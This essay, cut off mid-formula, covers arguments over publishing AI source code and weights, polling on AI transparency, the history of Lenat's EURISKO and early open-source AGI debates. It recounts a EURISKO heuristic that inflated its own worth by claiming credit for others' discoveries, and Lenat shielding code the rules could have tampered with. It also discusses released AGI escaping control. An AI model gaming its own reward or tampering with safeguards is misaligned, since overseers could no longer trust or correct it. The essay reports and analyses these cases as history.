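# Demands to see the source code behind AGI progress, and whether public release helps or hurts safety

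## What "the source" of an AI system is, and why people ask to see it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. People have claimed for decades that AGI is near, and for about as long, others have asked to see their programs. Developers have often declined, variously saying that the code would be useless to a stranger, dangerous in the wrong hands, or copied by a competitor. Critics have replied that it is more dangerous to have a powerful system that only its owners can examine. The dispute began over programs that one person could write and read. By December 2026, it concerned models made of billions or trillions of learned numbers, some free to download and others kept on their developers' servers.

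Outsiders understandably ask to see the source because company heads forecast machines cleverer than any human, while the products on sale look modest. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* sets predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta beside Microsoft Copilot's attempts to make Excel spreadsheets. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, found the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in where it is heading. Outsiders can reasonably ask the builders to prove their forecasts by showing the program, but a modern AI system has no single part that can be called the program.

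### From code to weights

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and computers carry out. In a traditional chess program, some line of it set the value of a queen at about nine pawns. Anyone who knew the programming language could find that line, disagree with it and change it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same point with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system: humans programmed it, developers can read and modify its source, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from that source. (The Initiative is the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.)

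A neural network comes about differently. Its developers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called weights, and they start with weights chosen at random. For a language model, the program takes a piece of text, predicts what comes next and measures how wrong the prediction was. It then nudges each weight *w* by a rule:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the size of the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, and η is a small step size that the developers choose. The program repeats this step on more text an enormous number of times. Later stages of training also adjust the weights, using conversations or problems with checkable answers.

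The training rule is in standard textbooks, but what a particular model can do depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. No programmer wrote them, and reading them would tell a person very little about how the model behaves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Reading one per second without a break would take almost 89,000 years.

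Taken literally, a request for "the source" is a request for the code, which is the least informative part of an AI system. The code shows the method, but the abilities are in the weights. The means of reproducing those abilities are in the training recipe, which is the developer's record of which data, settings and steps went into the model, and in what order. The finished model usually runs inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A developer can also publish results, such as test scores, demonstrations or a mathematical proof, while keeping everything else private.

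| Artefact | Check a claim | Inspect for faults | Run | Modify | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Weakly: shows the method, not the ability | Yes, for bugs in the code | Only with weights | The code only | Only with data, settings and computing power |
| Weights, with code to run them | Yes, by testing the model | Partly: outsiders can probe them but not read them | Yes, on large enough hardware | Yes, by further training | No |
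| Training data | Partly: shows whether test answers were in it | Yes, for biased, private or planted material | No | No | One ingredient |
| Training recipe | Partly | Partly: shows what the developer did | No | No | Roughly, with the data and computing power |
| Harness | Partly: shows how much help the model had | Yes | Only with a model | Yes | No |
| Results | Yes, where a result stands on its own | No | No | No | No |

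The "rebuild" column needs the most caution. The Open Source Initiative notes that even a system's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably. An outsider with the full recipe would therefore get a similar model at best, and would have to pay for the computing. The "run" column also assumes access to expensive hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than any home computer has.

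Results can be the most convincing evidence of progress, even though they look like the poorest row in the table. A computer can check a formal proof without any access to the system that found it. A benchmark score is weaker evidence because readers have to trust whoever ran the test. Developers can also demonstrate progress in other ways without handing over a copy of the system.

### Open-source AI and open weights

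Developers and politicians often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition for AI is stricter. It names four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make real use of these freedoms, a recipient needs the "preferred form for making modifications", which is the form the original developers would want to work from if they were changing the system. For ordinary software that form is the source code, but for a machine-learning system the definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

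An open-weight model meets only part of this. Anyone can download its weights and then run it, test it and train it further, but the developer may not have published the training code or any description of the data. Under the Initiative's definition, a release that calls itself "open source weights" must include the data information and code used to produce them. A closed model is available only through its developer's website, app or programming interface.

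The hardest argument over the definition was about whether developers must share all their training data. Data shapes the weights, so it can seem to be the true source, and a definition that lets developers withhold some of it can seem too weak. A writer for All Things Open, a site about open-source software, at first agreed but changed their mind because source code gives explicit instructions, while data only influences a model through patterns. The Open Source Initiative adds that the law often permits training on data that it forbids anyone to share, such as medical records, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition therefore requires developers to share whatever data they legally can, say where to get the public and purchasable data, and describe the rest in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could assemble a matching dataset from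 its own patients.

Critics answered that anything less than the full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. Which side is right depends on what the asker wants to do. People who want to adapt a model rarely need the original data; the weights and training code are more useful to them. The definition serves them better than it serves people who doubt what AI developers say. To check whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers, for example, doubters need to search the data itself, not just read a description of it.

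In practice, few developers come close to either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. That finding concerns data disclosure, not compliance with the AI definition as a whole, since the ten criteria listed beside the comparison come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which doesn't cover training data. Fully open models are possible. When volunteers tested the draft AI definition, five models or families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's introduction also praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But most of the famous models fall short, and the "open" models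 discussed in arguments about safety are nearly always open-weight ones.

### Why people ask

Disbelief is one motive for asking to see the source, and a survey has now measured how far apart insiders' and outsiders' expectations of AI are. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about AI's future. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. It also reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how it would develop.

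That gap may exist because Anthropic's staff have worked with stronger tools for longer and know something others don't. Of those staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. Or they may be too ready to believe in the product that pays their salaries. A survey can't settle which explanation is right, and most of the evidence that could isn't public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. A sceptic may see this as another boast that nobody can check. Someone who believes it has reason to want the models examined but not released.

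Other people believe the claims but distrust those making them. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts and 20% for the federal government. The result is easier to believe because an AI company has no obvious interest in publishing it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development "represent your interests". Five percent said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

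People who speak in their own words tend to complain about money and impunity. One respondent told YouGov that the companies should stay out of rule-making because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a science teacher in Utah for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. She or he was angrier with the president, and summed up the official policy as "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Both people wanted someone outside the company to be able to object, but neither asked to download the source code.

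People also ask to see the source for safety reasons. The usual argument for full release is that published code is safer because more people can look for its faults. The polls point to a narrower demand for test results and independent review. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports answers from 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 89% supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results" of safety tests on their strongest systems, and an equal share supported review by independent third parties before deployment. Support for disclosure was almost the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%). These figures probably overstate how strongly people feel, because the published answers range only from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure" option. When the same poll asked whether the government or Anthropic was the better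 judge of a model's safety, and let people say they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 56% chose that answer.

People also prefer outside examiners when they can choose among several. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it.

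The wish for time to prepare is harder to measure with a single poll question, but the pace of AI plainly worries people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% and 2% in February, so the finding doesn't depend on one pollster. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected. People who feel surprised have good reason to want earlier notice of what the laboratories have, but less reason to want the systems themselves released, since publishing a working system helps everyone else catch up.

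Finally, some people ask to see the system because they want to use it on their own terms without renting it, a motive that has little to do with suspicion. Mozilla's account opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones that have no signal. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of the developers who used AI models used open ones and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and chose appealing examples, but these users do need the weights, and a published safety report can't replace them.

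### What the polls leave out

None of the poll questions described so far was about source code. The closest thing to a question about the recipe is in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing with arguments on both sides, and 74% then favoured making companies disclose how their AI was trained. The proposal covered only AI that makes decisions about people in fields such as hiring, banking and health care, and companies would have disclosed the information to the government on request, not to the public. The best-known transparency figure is vaguer. Quinnipiac University found that 76% thought businesses were not "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", which covers employers that screen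 job applications with a chatbot as well as laboratories that train one.

Two older polls did ask about release, and respondents leaned against it. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that advocates a more cautious approach, found that 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% favoured it. In June 2024 TIME reported on another of the institute's polls and suggested that voters might be broadly sceptical of "open-source" AI, which the magazine described as letting companies release their source code. That description repeats the confusion discussed at the start of this section, because by 2024 the debate was mostly about weights.

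Both results call for caution because they are old by the standards of the field and come from an organisation with a position to advance. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. This was true of the AI Policy Institute's own later survey, *The AI Safety Majority*, which polled 1,007 likely voters in 2026 and found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. But people can oppose release and still support disclosure. If Verasight's 89% and the 47% from 2023 both held for the same population today, at least 36% of adults would want the safety results published and the model itself kept back.

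## EURISKO: celebrated results from unpublished code, 1976 to 2024

Asking for source code made more sense when an AI program consisted of little else. In the 1970s and early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote two such programs, AM and EURISKO. Their abilities came from rules that a patient programmer could have read and changed. Lenat wrote about both programs at length but never published EURISKO's code. For forty years people argued over whether it had done what he reported, and at least one of them thought the world was better off without the code.

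### How AM searched for mathematics

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, earned Lenat his doctorate in 1976. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based on interviews with Lenat, AM began with 115 concepts from set theory. Each concept was a record with labelled "slots" for its definition, examples, estimated worth and so on. AM also had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring concepts. It kept a ranked list of tasks, took the top one and ran whichever heuristics applied. These filled in slots, defined new concepts or added more tasks.

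One of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test that rarely came out true. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes how AM applied it to the test for whether two sets are equal. The original procedure took an element from the first set, checked that the second set contained it, deleted it from both and repeated. AM dropped the check and removed one element from each set at every step. The new test came out true whenever both sets ran out together, meaning they had the same number of elements. In this way AM got from sets to the idea of number.

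Another heuristic was to take an interesting function *f* and an extreme kind of output *b*, and study *f*⁻¹(*b*), the inputs that produce it. If *f* lists a number's divisors and *b* is any list of exactly two, the inputs are the prime numbers. For lists of three, AM found 4, 9, 25 and 49, and generated the conjecture that all such numbers are perfect squares.

Mathematicians knew all of this already, and after about 200 discoveries AM began to find less of value. For example, it defined numbers that were both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat attributed the decline to his heuristics, which he had written for sets and which suited arithmetic badly. To keep making discoveries, a program would have to produce new heuristics as well as new concepts.

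### Heuristics that change heuristics

EURISKO, which Lenat started in 1976, stored each heuristic in the same kind of record as a set or a number, so one heuristic could operate on another. Lenat's 1983 companion paper, *EURISKO*, follows one case of this from beginning to end.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, H12, had a good record, and another was to generalise any heuristic with a good record. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower one for whether it really was. The quick test joined its conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy, H12′, that joined them with OR, so meeting any one was enough. H12′ passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often than before, so the change gained nothing and EURISKO deleted H12′. It then generated several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND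 with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another forbade generalising the quick test at all. EURISKO followed each rule only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

Self-modification also let a heuristic inflate its own worth. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing. Whenever a conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules had full access to the code, they could have tampered with any safeguard too, so Lenat walled off a small part of the program that the rest couldn't modify. Someone fabricating results would have had little reason to invent this episode.

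### The fleets and the chips

EURISKO became famous through a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most players would bring. EURISKO varied the designs, simulated battles between them and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. This took 1,300 hours of computer time and, by Johnson's count, about 10,000 battles.

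Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the national tournament in July 1981. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy lost all twenty of its ships within five exchanges, while EURISKO still had more than forty. Most opponents resigned early, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

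Lenat openly said that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat also said that each morning he read the night's results, deleted those of EURISKO's rules he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, without explaining how he arrived at those figures, and added that neither could have won alone.

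According to his paper, the runner-up's fleet in 1981 also had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. Retellings rarely mention this. If another player could reach a similar design, presumably without EURISKO, the winning fleet is weaker evidence of a remarkable program than it first seems.

The other celebrated results were in the design of three-dimensional computer chips. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, supplied the expertise, and early on he moved the search from the behaviour of individual charges to the simpler level of conducting paths. EURISKO produced a compact device that carried out two logical operations, NAND and OR, at once. It also produced a tiny memory cell because of a programming error. A missing condition joined the right edge of the design grid to the left, so the cell would work only on the surface of a Möbius strip. Lenat illustrates one of his heuristics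 with an inverter that was the first chip of this kind successfully made, but he doesn't clearly say that EURISKO designed it. Gibbons co-wrote a paper on the circuit work, so it is unlikely that the results were simply made up, but this doesn't show how much of the design came from the program.

### The 1984 critique and the reply

Academic doubts began with AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it to illustrate AI researchers' bad habit of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They compared Lenat's claims with his published description of how AM worked and found the techniques obscure. In several places they had to guess what the code did.

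Lenat conceded that his critics' guesses were mostly right and that some of his descriptions had been sloppy. The 243 rules in his thesis were about 150 in the code, because he had programmed some groups of rules as single large blocks. But he maintained that he had described AM's control structure correctly, and that the parts his critics found obscure, which wrote and tested tiny programs, were central to how it worked.

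*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, the published reply by Lenat and Brown, traced AM's limits to its failure to find powerful new heuristics. It also gave a fuller explanation, which Lenat's 1983 paper shared: AM had been altering short pieces of Lisp, the programming language he used, rather than really searching among mathematical ideas. Lisp expresses simple mathematics very briefly. A "set of sets", for instance, took two lines to define, one saying that the thing is a set and the other that every member of it is too. Changing "set" to "list" in both places gives another sensible concept, a list of lists. The same method failed on heuristics, some of which had parts over a page long, because almost any change produced nonsense. Lenat then divided each heuristic among dozens of small slots. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful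 rules.

This is a good explanation of why AM worked, and Lenat admitted that it made AM's success look more like a fluke. It does much less to answer the complaint about method. Other people at Stanford could at least run AM, and its thesis gave the location of the files, but readers had only Lenat's account of EURISKO. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later wrote on the Usenet discussion network that AM had shown novel behaviour but was a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

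Ken Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to build on the work by writing Cyrano, a new version of EURISKO that arrived at numbers from set theory, as AM had. But in *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that the promise of AM "was not borne out", since no automated super-mathematicians had followed it. Lenat turned to Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts. A history of EURISKO maintained by members of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, attributes the move to EURISKO's need for many hand-entered concepts and heuristics in every new subject.

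### The 2009 dispute over rebuilding it

In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer who apparently posted on that forum as cousin_it complained that Lenat had refused requests for the code and that, as far as the programmer knew, nobody had seriously tried to confirm his results. The programmer wondered whether it had all been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues, and proposed that forum members write an open-source version to settle the matter.

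The comparison with Clever Hans is apt, because someone who reads a program's output every morning and keeps the promising parts can supply the judgement without meaning to. Some commenters went further and suspected a mechanical Turk, a fake machine with a person hidden inside. Others replied that a newcomer doesn't beat devoted players two years running by luck, so the program must have been doing something, though perhaps only simulating battles for Lenat to evaluate. One suggested seeing EURISKO as a successful assistant to a person exploring unfamiliar rules, which fits Lenat's 60/40 split best. The sceptics also overstated how much Lenat worked alone. In his paper, he names Russ Greiner and Greg Harris as co-builders of the language beneath EURISKO, and reports that Ramano Rao used the program for work on games in the summer of 1981.

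A commenter soon put Lenat's detailed papers online, but after half an hour of reading, the programmer still couldn't work out the main loop. The 1983 paper does describe one, in which EURISKO chooses a topic, then a task, then the heuristics to run, and reviews the outcome. But the paper doesn't give the hundreds of rules in runnable form, so anyone rebuilding EURISKO would have had to reinvent much of it.

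Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who in 2001 had set out reasons against open-sourcing an AI, replied that he was glad the source was unpublished and that rebuilding it would not benefit humanity. He doubted that Lenat had left it unpublished for safety reasons. He thought a safe self-improving AI would have to modify itself precisely, based on an exact theory of its own intelligence, whereas EURISKO modified itself by keeping whatever worked. Yudkowsky thought this approach would end in catastrophe if people pursued it far enough, although he said EURISKO had taken only a first step.

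Much depends on how many more steps there were, and one participant who shared the worry said they had no idea. Another commenter replied that secrecy mainly helps a rogue developer outsmart everyone else, so careful researchers should know as much as reckless ones. Others thought experiments with small self-modifying programs might lead to the theory Yudkowsky wanted.

A commenter called rwallace turned the argument round: fear of AI could scare off the researchers whose tools humanity would need to survive its other problems. A critic broke this scenario into six conditions, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them:

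0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00002

That is about one chance in 50,000. But the inputs were guesses, and multiplying probabilities this way can make almost any detailed scenario look negligible. A sceptic could have produced an equally small number for Yudkowsky's fear, which also depended on several conditions: someone had to rebuild EURISKO, someone had to extend it a long way, and the result had to escape control.

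### The code turns up

Lenat died in August 2023. On 24 November, a programmer was chatting online about Lenat's old AM thesis, which listed the names of the program's four files. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search for those filenames led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat had told people he had kept no copies, but the archive held AM, EURISKO and files for the Traveller game, all behind a password until his death. In 2024, a user called seveno4 got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in a revived version of Interlisp, a Lisp system from EURISKO's era.

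EURISKO existed and still works, which rules out the crudest suspicions. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to compile, load and start the program, but reports no fleets or circuits. It is still unknown whether EURISKO, running overnight on its own, would get from twenty large ships to anything like the winning fleet of 96, or whether the heuristics it wrote for itself helped at all. A simple program that varied designs and kept the winners might have done as well.

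*Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes a recent test of this kind on another early AI program, using the reconstructed original code of the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover from 1956. That program's reputation rests on a definite score, 38 of 52 theorems proved in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of EURISKO, which would be harder to test. Testers would need the 1981 rules of the game and a copy of the program that didn't already contain the winning designs. Archived files can also mix versions. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the rest. Testers would also have to decide whether to reproduce Lenat's morning interventions. Leaving them out would be most informative, because it would show how much the program could do on its own.

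Anyone has been able to download EURISKO since late 2023, and no harm from it has come to light. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who feared what people might build from the program, because by 2023 anyone with that ambition had far better places to start. There is also no sign that withholding the code protected anyone, since Lenat had published enough for Haase to write his own version. Secrecy most clearly harmed the science, because Lenat, the only person who could have explained what he did each morning, had died by the time outsiders could run the program.

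## The first arguments about open-source AGI, 2000 to 2012

Lenat had finished EURISKO long before anyone argued about publishing it. From about 2000, small groups began announcing plans to build AGI, and outsiders asked for their code before much of it existed. One group was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its goal was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for humanity's benefit. Another was Novamente, the company of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. From 2008, its developers moved parts of their private code into OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

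The two groups overlapped. Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in 2007, and the Institute helped found OpenCog. By 2012 the Institute had come to prefer closed development, according to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). People on both sides expected AGI to change the world but disagreed about who should be able to read its source code.

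### Yudkowsky's practical reasons

In July 2001 someone posting as Reason asked on a mailing list why the Singularity Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website for sharing open-source code, and whether ten or twenty part-time volunteers could do any harm. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that the Institute might open-source some of its tools, but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of project for open source. He had once planned to open-source it, but changed his mind after reading Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how open-source projects work.

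He gave three reasons. Open-source development works best when programmers already understand what they are building. The makers of Linux did, because other versions of the Unix operating system already existed. Volunteers seldom join until running code does something impressive, and an AGI might need an enormous amount of code before it could manage "Hello world". An AI would also probably need a close-knit team, especially at the start, but open-source contributors work separately and coordinate only loosely.

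Reason had asked whether open-sourcing the work would be "a bad thing", but none of these reasons was about danger. Yudkowsky may already have been worried about it and not said so. By 2009 he had reached much the same conclusion on quite different grounds. He was glad that Lenat had never published EURISKO, because of what people might build from it.

Reason (2001) disputed all three points in *RE*, a message sent under the same subject line a little over two hours later. Reason argued that any software project fails without a plan for dividing up the work, whether or not the code is public, and that a half-finished tool or a demonstration model is enough to attract developers. Reason agreed that a small team should do the first design, but in every project Reason had seen, at least 80% of the programming time went on completing things already specified and prototyped. The Institute could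 therefore publish a framework with gaps and see who turned up to fill them.

Reason's plan needed a design worth dividing up, and Reason admitted to having seen no real implementation of the Institute's ideas. But in 2016 Goertzel took a similar view of the programming. He compared AGI to an operating system kernel, the sort of intricate technical work that open-source programmers do well, and contrasted it with user interfaces, which companies usually do better.

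Yudkowsky's reasons also explain only why a small team might want to write an AGI in private, not why it should keep the code to itself once the program works.

### Sandberg's eight cases

People began to argue about danger when they asked what would happen after publication. Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reduced the matter to three yes-or-no assumptions in *Re: Is this safe/prudent?* (2003), a message to another mailing list: whether an AI can rapidly improve itself; whether the threshold is high, meaning that even the starting program, or "seed", is very complex; and whether the resulting AI would have a large effect on the world. The possible combinations of answers make eight cases.

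| Case | Rapid self-improvement | Threshold | Effect | Who could build it | Spreading the source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Low | Small | Many people, little by little | Not discussed |
| 2 | No | Low | Large | A broad research community | Not discussed |
| 3 | No | High | Small | Perhaps nobody, as few would fund the effort | Not discussed |
| 4 | No | High | Large | Only a huge project | Not discussed |
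| 5 | Yes | Low | Small | Small groups, even amateurs | Sensible, because it speeds up development |
| 6 | Yes | Low | Large | Small groups, even amateurs | Alarming, unless AI is almost certain to be safe |
| 7 | Yes | High | Small | Only a huge project | Makes little difference |
| 8 | Yes | High | Large | Only a huge project | Makes little difference, beyond inviting expert criticism |

Sandberg set aside the first four cases, although he thought versions of them were real possibilities and that most academic AI researchers believed in them. Sharing code looks most useful in case 2, where progress needs many researchers and no single launch is decisive.

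Case 6 was his nightmare, and he thought Yudkowsky believed it. Setting up an authority to control AI would take time, and meanwhile countless amateurs, companies and states could be experimenting, any of whom might launch an AI. His remarks suggest that he would find public release alarming in this case, since it would give all of them a head start. He also realised that governments would act on how powerful they thought AI was, even if they were wrong, so he changed the third assumption to perceived effect. If politicians came to share Yudkowsky's view, he thought they would treat AI programmers like people who made bioweapons at home: "Expect marines kicking in doors."

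Someone who believed in case 6 therefore had good reason to keep quiet, and Sandberg suspected that some people were already working on seeds in their cellars. Outsiders can learn very little about progress from a programmer's silence, because both someone on the verge of AGI and someone who had nothing would keep quiet.

His verdict on cases 7 and 8 seems too relaxed. It is right for an unfinished program, because a fragment of a very hard project doesn't give amateurs the skill to finish it. But if the hard part is finding the design, publishing a finished program turns case 8 into case 6 immediately, because other people then need only the means to run it.

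### Hibbard's argument from power

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was more afraid of the people who would own an AGI. In his 2008 paper *Open Source AI*, he argued that whoever designed and paid for superhuman AI would be making decisions for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not. That made them humanity's agents, just as elected officials are agents of the voters. Agents sometimes serve themselves, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard thought that for AI this had to include the design.

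His second argument was about errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly however much it changed itself. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had produced a proof that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard rejected the distinction, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. This was too hasty, since a programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move it rates highest without proving that it will win.

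This mistake doesn't undermine the rest of the argument. If there can be no guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof is possible, it may well contain errors that other mathematicians would find. Outsiders would also need the code to check that the program meets the conditions of the proof, because the programmers may have built something slightly different from the design it covers.

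Hibbard also expected openness to make politics less hostile by reassuring people that experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He found the Institute's attitude puzzling. Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion, yet held that AI needed strict constraints to avoid disaster, and Hibbard did not see who other than governments could enforce them.

Hibbard drew his evidence from his own software. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and none of his fears came true. Users were generous, and the mailing lists never had a flame war. He called this evidence anecdotal. It is also a poor guide to AGI because nobody could do much damage with Vis5D.

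His answer to malicious and incompetent users was that well-meaning people would have to build better AIs first, and those AIs would stop the bad ones. He thought democracies would win that race because they led in science and their governments controlled more technology than anyone else. He also thought they would have time to react, because progress up to human level would be gradual and people would get used to talking to computers and living with household robots. Even after the first human-level AI, years or decades might pass before an intelligence explosion, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world.

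The prediction that the public would meet weaker AI first, often by talking to it, has held up well. The argument about learning time has a flaw. Unlike a child, a copy of a trained program starts with everything the original has learned, so only the first AI needs the years of schooling.

Hibbard answered the comparison to nuclear and biological weapons more convincingly. He accepted that secrecy about those weapons had arguably helped humanity. But he argued that they are useful only for killing, and that a ruling group has reason not to use them because it would wreck its own economy and lose its legitimacy. A group that used AI selfishly would suffer neither harm. It would grow more powerful, and could even use its AI to stop anyone else from building one.

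### Goertzel and Pitt's more cautious case

Goertzel and Pitt, who were working on OpenCog at the time, made weaker claims than Hibbard had. Their intuition favored openness, but they said there were respectable arguments against it and thought it impossible to weigh the two sides rigorously. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also repeated Raymond's many-eyes argument and added that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design they aren't allowed to see.

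Their most original point was that secrecy might not even keep the program from dangerous people. Outsiders could seize a closed project by force or subvert its leaders, and a member could leave with the code for money, for power or after a quarrel. A group's belief that it is immune to these threats is not reliable.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that terrorists might take an open-source AGI and turn it into something terrible. They replied that dangerous technical knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn a paper into a working machine. The observation was fair, but it covers knowledge that takes skill to apply, and a finished program that anyone can start takes much less. They admitted that they couldn't estimate how much protection this lack of skill offered.

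They also wanted developers to start serious work on AGI soon, while slower computers and cruder tools would hold back progress and leave time for work on ethics to keep up. They wanted an AGI's early self-improvement to be slow, with many people involved. That is easier to arrange inside one project than across every copy of its code, a difficulty they described in a scenario about an "AGI Nanny", a system that would watch over humanity and block more advanced AI until people understood it better. They noted that a team building the Nanny might end up racing a team that wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, with each using its own version of the same public code.

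### The hastiest party

In 2010, a commenter on LessWrong had used this kind of race to make a general argument against open-source AGI. People who receive the source code can inspect it for errors, but they can also launch it. Suppose a team has an AGI that is nearly ready, but is holding back until it has better safety measures. If the team publishes the code, it no longer controls when the AGI is launched. Everyone who has the code can make that decision separately, perhaps after changing the AGI's goals to suit themselves, so the hastiest party launches first.

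Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each of *n* holders of the code has an independent chance *p* of launching too early. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

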